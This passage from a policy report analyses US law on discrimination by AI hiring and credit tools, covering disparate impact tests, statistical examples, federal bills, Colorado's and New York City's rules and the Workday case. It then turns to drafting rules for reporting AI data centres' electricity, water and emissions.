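The developer may also have chosen the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examined software that picked out patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. The software predicted costs well, but cost was a poor measure of sickness because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. As a result, the software rated the Black patients as healthier. The paper calculated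 that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients flagged for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A supermarket could make the same mistake by training its software to find cashiers who stay for a year. Someone who quit because the store kept changing her shifts would count as a bad hire, and the software would score similar applicants lower. A law that only banned protected traits as inputs would not cover any of these cases, so it has to regulate results as well.

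### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. If the hiring software takes sex as an input and gives women lower scores, that is disparate treatment, even if the employer has no hostility toward women. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice excludes more of one group without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognized it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required diplomas and test scores that excluded many Black workers, and it had never shown that these requirements were related to the jobs.

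All the main statutes ban disparate treatment. They give much less even protection against disparate impact.

| Field | Statute | Status of the disparate impact test |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs (race, color, religion, sex, national origin) | Title VII | Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 |
| Jobs (age 40 and over) | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | The Supreme Court accepted it in 2005, with an easier defense for employers |
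| Housing | Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court accepted it in 2015 by five votes to four |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | It rests on a regulation, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it |

Federal appeals courts covering Florida, Illinois and some other states have further limited the age statute by holding that only employees, not job applicants, can bring a disparate impact claim under it. In those states the 58-year-old applicant couldn't use the test to challenge software that favors recent graduates, though a cashier already working at the store could challenge a promotion tool that did the same. The applicant could still argue under Title VII that the software disadvantages women.

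### A worked example

Suppose the supermarket's software screens 200 men and 200 women, and selects 100 of the men and 70 of the women for interviews. The women's selection rate, 35%, is 0.70 times the men's rate of 50%. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so the software fails this test.

The gap might still be luck. Overall the software selected 170 of 400 people, or 42.5%. If it had the same selection rate for both sexes, the standard error of the difference would be

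√(0.425 × 0.575 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.049

The actual difference is 0.15, or about three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about once in 400 tries. Courts usually start to take a gap seriously at two or three standard errors.

The guideline and the statistical test can disagree, because the guideline takes no account of how many people applied.

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Difference in standard errors |
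|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 100 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 0.70 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 of 20,000 | 9,000 of 20,000 | 0.90 | 10.0 |

A small shop with 40 applicants can fail the four-fifths guideline because of a difference that could easily be chance. A national chain with 40,000 applicants can pass it even when women lose 1,000 interviews to a disparity that chance can't explain. AI vendors operate at the national chain's scale, so Congress shouldn't make the guideline a safe harbor for them.

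These numbers are only the first step in a Title VII case. The challenger must also identify the practice that caused the gap, unless she can show that the parts of the selection process can't be separated for analysis. Suppose she finds that the software marks down anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. The employer then has to prove that this rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Records showing that cashiers who had been out of work that long make more mistakes at the till might be enough, but a vendor's general promise of accuracy would not.

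If the employer proves necessity, the challenger can still win, but she must show that another method meets the employer's need with less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it. A short till test that predicted mistakes equally well and selected 100 men and 90 women would be a strong candidate.

### Why a tool can't be fair in every sense

The supermarket might answer that its software is equally accurate for men and women, which could be true in one sense of "accurate" and false in another. Suppose someone could find out how all 400 applicants would have done in the job, and learned that 100 of the men and 82 of the women would have done it well.

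| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected applicants who would do well | 80 of 100 (80%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| Rejected applicants who would have done well | 20 of 100 (20%) | 26 of 130 (20%) |
| Good applicants the software rejects | 20 of 100 (20%) | 26 of 82 (32%) |
| Poor applicants the software selects | 20 of 100 (20%) | 14 of 118 (12%) |

The first two rows show that the software is equally calibrated, because its verdict means the same thing for women and men. But the error rates in the last two rows differ, and a woman who would be good at the job is about 1.6 times as likely to be rejected as an equally good man. To give women the same error rates as men, the software would have to select about 89 women. Only about 74% of them would do well, compared with 80% of the selected men, so the software would no longer be equally calibrated.

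*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that no tool can have both equal calibration and equal error rates across groups unless the groups have the same base rate (here, the share of good applicants) or the tool predicts perfectly. Chouldechova reached a similar result independently. A statute that demanded "equal accuracy" without defining it could therefore be impossible to obey.

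The base rates may be wrong. If the 82 and the 100 came from supervisors' ratings, and supervisors underrate women, the software would look calibrated while repeating the supervisors' bias. The disparate impact test handles this problem fairly well because it starts with who was selected and requires the employer to justify the result, including the performance measure behind it. Congress doesn't need to pick one fairness formula for every use of AI. It could require companies to report selection rates and both kinds of error, and leave the parties to dispute whether the results are justified.

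### The federal retreat since April 2025

Executive Order 14281, signed by President Trump on April 23, 2025, set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." It directed agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing such liability and the Attorney General to begin repealing the Justice Department's rules on it.

Agencies have since carried out much of this. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its staff to close nearly all pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove the test from its credit rules. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed to withdraw its disparate impact rule.

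Workers can still sue under Title VII and tenants under the Fair Housing Act, but they must now find a lawyer and pay for the statistical evidence themselves. Recipients of Justice Department money face even less pressure, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private people can't sue to enforce the rules the department has now repealed. Without the bureau's rule, lenders' liability for disparate impact depends on how courts read a statute that doesn't mention effects.

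A new law that only banned AI uses that violate existing civil rights law would have all of these gaps. So would a law that used the term "disparate impact" but left an agency to define it, because the next administration could redefine the term so narrowly that it had no effect. The statute itself should set out what a challenger must show, what the company must prove in reply, and how either side can use evidence of a better alternative.

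### The two federal bills

Senator Edward Markey and Rep. Yvette Clarke reintroduced the first bill on December 2, 2025, according to the Office of Rep. Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). It contains its own test. The second bill, from Senator Ron Wyden and Clarke, would make companies study their systems but wouldn't ban discrimination.

| | AI Civil Rights Act | Algorithmic Accountability Act |
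|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Jobs, education, housing, utilities, health care, credit, insurance, criminal justice, elections, public benefits and more | Jobs, education, housing, utilities, health care, loans, family planning, legal services |
| Companies covered | Any developer or commercial deployer | Large companies and some of their suppliers |
| Ban on discrimination | Yes, including disparate impact | None |
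| Before deployment | Preliminary review; independent audit if harm is plausible | Impact assessment and a report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| After deployment | Annual review; independent audit if harm occurred | Continuing assessment and an annual report |
| Notice to the public | Full disclosure and a short notice of up to 500 words | Company assesses whether it gives clear notice |
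| Appeal | FTC must write rules on appeals to a human | Company assesses whether people can appeal |

Neither bill has advanced. In June, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the AI Civil Rights Act as introduced, and LegiScan's *US SB2164* (2025) lists the Algorithmic Accountability Act as pending in the Senate Commerce Committee.

The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would bar developers and deployers from offering or using an algorithm in a way that causes or contributes to a disparate impact. A difference in results would be unlawful if the company couldn't show that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, or if an alternative could serve that interest with a smaller difference.

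This test is tougher on companies than Title VII. In the supermarket case, the court would presume that the software is a single practice, so the challenger wouldn't need to find the rule about employment gaps. The employer could also be liable without having refused the till test, as long as the test would work. The presumption makes sense for AI, because an outsider usually can't tell which of a model's inputs produced the disparity. But the bill doesn't specify who must prove that an alternative would work. If the company had to prove that no better alternative existed, it might never be able to. Congress should require the challenger to prove that an alternative would work, and give her the access to the software she needs to do so.

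The bill sets no minimum size for a difference, and it lists 16 protected characteristics, including income level and limited English proficiency. Suppose a company tests a perfectly fair tool for all 16 and flags any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 56%. Raising the threshold to three standard errors would cut that to about 4%. A good definition would combine that threshold with a minimum size, measured as a ratio or by the number of people affected, so that the national chain's 1,000 lost interviews would count.

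The bill defines disparate impact as a differential effect "on the basis of" a protected characteristic. That phrase could undermine the whole test, because courts often read it as requiring that the trait itself motivated the decision. A company could argue that it rejected women on the basis of employment gaps, not sex. Replacing the phrase with "across groups defined by" would remove that argument.

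The definitions are also too narrow for the list of covered decisions. The list includes bail, sentencing and predictive policing, but the definition of a deployer covers only those who use an algorithm for a commercial act. A court that uses a risk score to set bail doesn't appear to qualify, so the duties would fall mainly on the company that sold the software.

Before a covered algorithm is used, the developer and the deployer would each have to decide whether harm is plausible. If not, they would file that finding with the FTC. If so, each would have to hire an independent auditor to examine matters such as the training data, results for different groups and possible alternatives. A company would then have to take reasonable measures against any harm the audit found, and certify that the algorithm isn't likely to cause harm or a disparate impact. Each year the deployer would review the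 algorithm's actual effects and, after a full assessment, send the developer a summary. The developer could then learn, for example, that a tool that looked fine in testing rejects too many older applicants in practice.

The double audit is wasteful, though. If 500 stores bought the same résumé software and used it unchanged, the bill could require 501 audits before deployment. Congress could let deployers rely on the developer's audit as long as they use the software the way the auditor tested it.

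The bill would give the rejected cashier less than its length suggests. She would receive a general notice about the software and, eventually, a right to appeal to a human under rules the FTC would have two years to write. Those rules would also cover when people could ask for a human decision from the start. The bill wouldn't require the store to tell her why the software rejected her. It only orders the FTC to study whether such explanations are feasible.

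The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) has more modest aims. It would require covered companies to compare a new system with the process it replaces, test it before and after deployment, and examine whether it performs differently by race, sex, age, disability and other traits. Companies would have to attempt to eliminate or reduce likely serious harms and record a compelling reason for any they left in place. LegisLetter's *H.R. 5511* lists the House version's thresholds for coverage as more than $50 million in average annual receipts, more than $250 million in equity value, or data on more than a million consumers.

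The comparison with the old process is the bill's best idea. Software that selects women at 70% of the men's rate is bad, but if the managers it replaced selected them at 50%, banning it would make things worse. Neither figure would excuse the employer under Title VII, but a regulator deciding which systems to pursue first should know both.

The bill's main loophole is that a company has to test for differences only "to the extent possible," and only for traits on which it has information. An employer that never asks applicants their race might therefore never have to check for racial bias. Congress could require companies without this information to estimate the differences, for example from a voluntary survey that hiring managers never see.

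It is also slow. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, companies might not have to assess anything until July 2031, by which time they would probably have replaced their current hiring tools several times.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Employers and other deployers of high-risk systems would have needed a risk management program and impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations," according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

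Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and businesses, with many in the technology industry worried that the 2024 law would drive companies out of the state.

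Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The remaining provisions mostly give people rights after a decision has been made. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

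If the supermarket were in Denver, it would have to post a notice that it uses such software. After rejecting the 230 applicants, it would have 30 days to send each of them a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it. The 58-year-old could then ask for the name and version of the tool, its developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. If the software had the wrong dates for her last job, she could correct them, but she couldn't demand that the score be corrected.

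She could also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The law defines this review well. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the software's answer. But the store owes her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," and by the time she asks, it may have filled every cashier job. Congress could require employers to offer the review before they fill the position, or to consider an applicant whose review succeeds for the next opening.

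None of these documents would show her that the software selected women at 70% of the men's rate, because Colorado no longer requires anyone to calculate this. All 130 rejected women could receive accurate letters without learning that they had grounds for a discrimination claim. Federal drafters should copy Colorado's individual notices, which are better than those in the AI Civil Rights Act, but add the testing that Colorado dropped.

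Discrimination through software remains illegal under Colorado's older civil rights laws. The replacement bill, as introduced, created no new private right to sue but set out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in cases under those laws. The final version also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for another's discriminatory use, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Neither the developer nor the deployer can therefore use a contract to shift all of the risk, which gives both a reason to check the tool.

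Colorado's definition of covered software is also worth copying. California's own rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, while Colorado's law applies when the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If software ranked 400 applicants and a manager read only the top 170, she might count as the decision-maker in California if she reviewed those applications properly, even though the other 230 people were rejected because of the software's ranking.

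Colorado's start date isn't fully secure. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was still going in October. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the White House was also still trying to override state AI laws, with a July proposal that still named Colorado's repealed one.

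Colorado's attorney general has until January 1 to adopt detailed rules, which could leave companies almost no time to read them before they apply. At an October 26 hearing, business groups asked for more time. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for 12 months after the final rules and an estimate of their cost. The state had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The Chamber has a good point about timing, and Congress could address it by starting the duties a fixed period after the final rules instead of on a fixed date. But the law already gives companies some protection, because until 2030 the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before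 suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has required bias audits for longer than any other US jurisdiction. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. Employers must publish selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The law doesn't require audits for age or disability, so an audit needn't cover the 58-year-old's main complaint.

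For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

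The New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, was more critical of the city. The agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected most of the calls.

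The low number of complaints isn't surprising, since applicants often don't know that an employer used software to assess them. The law also discourages disclosure. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.70 must publish evidence that a plaintiff could use, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation. The employer with the bad audit can also keep using the tool, because the law sets no passing score.

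We can learn little from New York's experience about whether audits reduce discrimination, since so few took place. But it is strong evidence against letting employers quietly exempt themselves. The AI Civil Rights Act addresses this by requiring companies to file a finding even when they think no harm is plausible. The FTC could then receive far more findings than it could read. If 600,000 businesses filed one a year and the FTC hired all 500 extra staff the bill allows, each new employee would have 1,200 to check, or about five every working day. It would be more realistic to require filings only from developers and large deployers, and to check a random sample of the filings thoroughly.

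### Quotas, costs and existing law

Opponents of the disparate impact test argue that it pushes employers toward quotas. An employer that fears a lawsuit may decide it is safest to hire from each group at similar rates, whatever the applicants' merits. Order 14281 rests largely on this argument, and Justice Antonin Scalia made a version of it in 2009.

Since 1991, Title VII has banned different cutoffs by race or sex, though they can be a tempting way to pass the four-fifths guideline. If the supermarket lowered the cutoff score for women just enough to select ten more, 80 of 200 women would get interviews and the ratio would be exactly 0.80, enough to pass, but the software would be no better at finding good cashiers. The law instead encourages the till test, which drops a bad criterion for everyone.

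The objection has more force against the AI Civil Rights Act, which sets no minimum difference and does not explicitly ban separate cutoffs. A new statute should apply that ban to every field it covers. It should also give some protection to a company that searched seriously for less discriminatory alternatives, kept a record of the search and adopted what it found, so that the company has a better defense than matching numbers across groups.

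Small deployers can fairly object to the cost. Colorado's law has no exemption for small businesses and also covers nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. California's rules generally leave out businesses with less than about $28 million in annual revenue unless they trade heavily in personal data. If an audit cost $20,000, a café that hires ten people a year would pay $2,000 per hire. It would also learn almost nothing from the audit, because with 40 applicants even a ratio of 0.70 could be due to chance.

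A size exemption alone would leave that café's applicants with no protection. Requiring the vendor to test the software would be better. If 500 cafés with 40 applicants each use the same software, the vendor can pool 20,000 applications and find gaps between groups that no café could detect alone. Each café would still give notice and offer a human review, which cost little. Pooled results can hide a problem at a café that changed the settings, for example by rejecting everyone with an employment gap. A deployer that changes how the tool scores people should therefore have to get its own test.

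The most serious objection is that existing law is enough. The best evidence for it is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated some applicant screening to it.

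In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. The group could be very large, since Workday said in a court filing that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. If the claim succeeds, it would show that a 1967 statute can apply to an AI vendor whose tool thousands of employers use.

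But these rulings settled who could bring the case and against whom, not whether the software discriminates. Mobley first sued in February 2023, so it took more than two years to get that far. He also had unusually clear hints that a machine had rejected him, while most applicants send a few applications to each of several systems and hear nothing back. The agent theory depends on how much of the decision an employer hands over, so a vendor could try to escape it by calling its scores advice. A statute could make vendors directly responsible for the hiring software they sell.

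Existing law also leaves unsettled whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims for age discrimination. Some appeals courts have ruled that they can't, and those rulings don't bind Judge Lin's court, but an applicant in Florida is subject to one. Congress could fix this for every hiring method, automated or not, by adding the words "or applicants for employment" to one paragraph of the age discrimination statute.

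## Writing the energy and environmental reporting rules

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), an energy permitting law that also requires new AI data centers to cover the electricity costs they add, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026). The law settles part of the argument over who pays for AI's electricity, but it does much less to reveal AI's electricity use, water use and pollution. The reporting duties its sponsors have described cover electricity sales, so a town would need another law to find out how much water a data center takes from its reservoir.

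An energy title could be that law. The drafter has to decide what operators must measure before deciding who reports it and how often.

### What to measure

Each quantity matters to different people, and each has a version that looks informative but isn't.

| Quantity | Who needs it most | A figure that would mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in a year | Energy planners | Purchases from the utility, if the site also runs its own gas turbines |
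| Peak load | Grid operators | Average load over the year |
| Water | Local water suppliers | A company-wide total |
| On-site generation | Neighbors and air regulators | The size of the generators without the hours they ran |
| Emissions | The public and investors | A total that counts only purchased clean energy contracts |
| Discarded hardware | Waste regulators | Tons discarded, without the share that someone reused |

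Peak load is the easiest figure to overlook. Suppose two sites each use 500,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, an average of 57 megawatts. One runs steadily, while the other reaches 110 megawatts on an August afternoon, when air conditioning use is high. The grid needs nearly twice as much capacity for the second site, but both would report the same annual total.

Annual reports with monthly figures would reveal this and show water use in the driest months. Forecasts need more frequent updates, perhaps every quarter, because companies often ask several utilities for power before choosing where to build. If a company asks four utilities for 500 megawatts each and builds one site, planners who add up the requests will expect 2,000 megawatts. The Energy Department argued to federal regulators in October that tracking whether projects start, shrink or disappear helps assign the cost of new power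 plants to the right customers (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

An annual company report is enough for hardware waste. A company that replaces 60,000 AI chips every three years discards 20,000 a year, and keeping them for five years would cut that to 12,000.

### Site, company, model or query

| Unit | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
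| Site | The burden on one grid, water supply and neighborhood | Whose models run there |
| Company | The overall trend | Where the burden falls |
| Model | The cost of training and running one product | Experiments and failed training runs |
| Query | The efficiency of one kind of use | How many queries there are |

A company could cut its total water use by 5% while doubling it in a county with a drought. A per-query figure can make a company look even better. If a company makes each query 33 times as efficient but handles 50 times as many queries, its electricity use still rises by about half.

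The statute should make the site the basic legal unit, because its operator has the meters and pays the bills, and the people most affected live nearby. Operators that rent space to other companies know how much power each tenant uses but often not what the tenant uses it for, so the statute should require large tenants to tell them.

Developers should report by model, because only they know which computation went into which model. The EU AI Act already requires them to document energy use by model, though not to publish it. A query is a poor basis for a legal duty because a one-line question and an agent's six hours of work can each count as one query. But companies like to publish per-query figures, so Congress could require any company that publishes them to publish the total alongside them.

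### Power usage effectiveness

The most common efficiency measure in the industry is power usage effectiveness, or PUE. It equals a site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so a perfect score is 1.0. If a site uses 120 MWh and its computers use 100 MWh, its PUE is 1.2, and the other 20 MWh go mostly to cooling and power losses.

PUE does not measure how efficiently the computers use energy. Suppose the site replaces its servers with new ones that do the same work using 50 MWh, and its overhead falls from 20 MWh to 15. Total use drops from 120 MWh to 65, but PUE worsens from 1.2 to 1.3.

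It also rewards cooling by evaporation, which saves electricity by using up water. The example below compares two ways of cooling the same computers for a year. It assumes that power plants consume 1.2 gallons of water per kilowatt-hour, roughly the national average implied by a 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government lab.

| | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
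| Electricity for computers | 100 million kWh | 100 million kWh |
| Total electricity | 110 million kWh | 125 million kWh |
| PUE | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Water consumed on site | 48 million gallons | Almost none |
| Water consumed at power plants | 132 million gallons | 150 million gallons |

The evaporative site has the better PUE but consumes 30 million more gallons of water overall, and the water it saves at power plants may be hundreds of miles from the town whose supply it uses. Evaporation may still be the right choice in a wet region with a dirty grid, but a reporting rule that required only PUE would push operators toward it everywhere. The form should therefore also require total electricity and on-site water use, with drinking water and recycled wastewater listed separately.

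### Two ways to count emissions

A company can calculate the emissions from its electricity based on the local grid or on the contracts it has purchased. The first method multiplies the electricity used by the grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour. The second counts electricity as clean if the company bought clean energy certificates for the same amount, even from a wind farm in another state.

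In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) studied 403 very large US data centers. The centers' electricity produced about 561 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, 52% more than the national average of 369 grams. Suppose a site at the 561-gram average uses 500,000 MWh a year, and its owner buys certificates for 450,000 MWh of solar power.

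| Method | Electricity that counts as fossil-heavy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Local grid | 500,000 MWh | 280,500 tons |
| Contracts, matched over the year | 50,000 MWh | 28,050 tons |
| Contracts, matched hour by hour | 300,000 MWh | 168,300 tons |

The first two totals differ by a factor of ten for the same machines. The third counts solar power only in the hours when the solar farm produced it. We assume this covers 40% of the site's use, since the data center also runs all night.

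A model's reported emissions can vary widely depending on whether they are calculated from the local grid or from purchased electricity contracts. Meta reported that training its Llama 3.1 models produced an estimated 11,390 tons of emissions based on the local grid and zero based on its contracts.

A company's promise to buy power for 15 years may replace a lot of coal power if it gets a wind farm built. But buying a certificate from a wind farm that would have run anyway changes very little, and readers can't tell from the total which kind the company bought. The GHG Protocol, whose accounting rules most large companies follow, already asks for two counts of emissions from purchased electricity, one based on the local grid and one based on the company's contracts. In 2025 it proposed that the contract count match clean power purchases to electricity use hour by hour. Congress should require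 both counts for every site, plus the direct emissions of any generators there. Otherwise companies will publicize the smaller count and readers will have to look for the other.

### The national figures and why they differ

The Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024) announced the Berkeley Lab estimates that Congress still cites most often. Data centers used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023 and could use between 325 and 580 TWh by 2028. The 255 TWh gap between those projections is larger than their total use in 2023.

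Other estimates cover different facilities and periods. The International Data Center Authority, an industry body, put the US load at 29.2 gigawatts in its *Global Data Center Report (2026)*. That load would come to about 256 TWh over a full year.

| Source | Period | Share of US electricity | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | 2023 | 4.4% | All data centers |
| Guidi and colleagues | May 2024 to April 2025 | At least 2.1% | 403 very large sites |
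| IDCA | 2026 | 6% | All data centers |
| Department of Energy | 2028 | 6.7% to 12% | All data centers |

These shares cover all computing, including video streaming and company email, not just AI. They also matter more locally than nationally. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, expected total US electricity use to grow by only 2% in both 2026 and 2027, with data centers and manufacturing as the main causes (Walton (2026), in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). That growth is manageable across the country, but it can be a serious problem if much of it is concentrated in one Virginia county.

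The estimates differ partly because nobody has totaled data centers' metered electricity use. The lab's newest study, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), combines server shipments with assumptions about how long servers last, how heavily they are used and how much power they draw. Small changes in those assumptions add up. Suppose an estimate starts with 100,000 AI servers rated at 10 kilowatts each. If they draw half their rated power on average, they need 500 megawatts. If they draw 80% and companies keep them for six years instead of four, so that 50% more are running, they need 1,200 megawatts.

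Metered data would correct the estimate of current use within a year or two. It would improve projections for 2030 less, because those also depend on how many chips companies buy and how many planned sites they finish, but forecasters would at least start from an accurate figure.

Water figures are older and weaker. The 2026 update has no chapter on water, so the best national estimates are still those in the lab's 2024 report. It estimated that data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023 and that the power plants supplying them consumed about 211 billion. It projected that the largest kinds of data centers would consume 16 to 33 billion gallons on site in 2028. News stories often quote one of the 2023 figures without saying which, although the power plant figure is about 12 times the on-site figure.

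### What companies publish about their models

The best-known disclosures date from mid-2025. Google's paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, and caused 0.03 grams of emissions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but did not explain how he got the figure. A life-cycle study commissioned by the French developer Mistral estimated that one of its models caused 1.14 grams of emissions and used 45 milliliters of water to produce a response of about a page.

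Mistral's water figure is more than 170 times Google's, and much of that gap probably comes from what each company counted. Google left out the water consumed at power plants, and adding it at the US average rate would raise its figure about fivefold. Google also based its emissions figure on the electricity contracts it had purchased. On the average US grid, the 0.24 watt-hours it reported would produce about 0.09 grams of emissions, three times the published number.

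Google's paper is still the most useful of the three because it explains its method. It counts idle machines and cooling, and it shows that counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours instead of 0.24. But it leaves out training, images and video, and a median barely reflects the heaviest users. For example, if 90 prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and 10 long agent tasks use 100 watt-hours each, the median is 0.2 and the average is about 10.

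At Google's figure for energy per prompt, a billion prompts a day would use about 88 million kWh a year, or roughly 0.05% of what US data centers used in 2023. This leaves out most of AI's electricity use, so readers could wrongly conclude that AI uses hardly any. A developer's report should give one total for training its models and another for running them, both calculated using a method that NIST sets for all developers.

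### The federal texts

| Text | Who would report | What they would report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Companies that volunteer | Effects over AI's whole life cycle | Expired in January 2025 |
| Clean Cloud Act | Data center operators | Electricity use and its sources | Introduced in 2025 |
| GRID Act | Data center operators | Current and future power use | Introduced |
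| BAAJA | Utilities | Electricity sold to data centers | Law |
| Form EIA-872 | Operators of sites of 1 megawatt or more | Energy use and related features of the site | Proposed |

Senator Markey introduced the AI Environmental Impacts Act in 2024. It would have had the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study AI's environmental effects within two years. NIST would have brought together experts on how to measure those effects and set up a voluntary reporting system. The bill had the broadest scope of these texts because it covered hardware from manufacture to disposal. But because reporting was voluntary, the reports would have come mainly from companies with clean power, since a company running gas turbines beside a school could have declined to report. Having NIST settle the methods first is worth keeping, as long as a deadline for mandatory reports follows.

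The Clean Cloud Act, from Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman, would have made reporting mandatory above a very low threshold of 100 kilowatts. It would also have charged operators for emissions above a limit that fell every year. The reporting requirement might have passed alone, but the charge made the bill a climate policy, which attracts opposition. The GRID Act, a bipartisan bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, has a similar problem. It would make operators publish their current and future power use, but NBC News reported that it would also push new data centers off the grid and give existing ones ten years to leave.

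BAAJA's reporting duty is narrower. Utilities would have to report their sales to data centers separately, according to a sponsor's fact sheet cited in Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026). The bill would also direct EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its existing survey of utilities, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. This reporting would cost little and be hard to evade, since utilities have little reason to understate their sales. But it would miss sites that generate all their own power, and the GRID Act would create more of them.

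### The Energy Information Administration's survey

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) can ask data centers about their energy use without a new statute. In the 1970s, when the problem was a shortage of supply, Congress gave the government broad powers to require reporting of energy data. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues for using those powers now that the problem is fast-growing demand.

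In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot studies of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, D.C., area. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) explained that the type of clearance it was using required the pilots to be voluntary. Warren and Hawley then announced that a mandatory survey would follow (Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, 2026).

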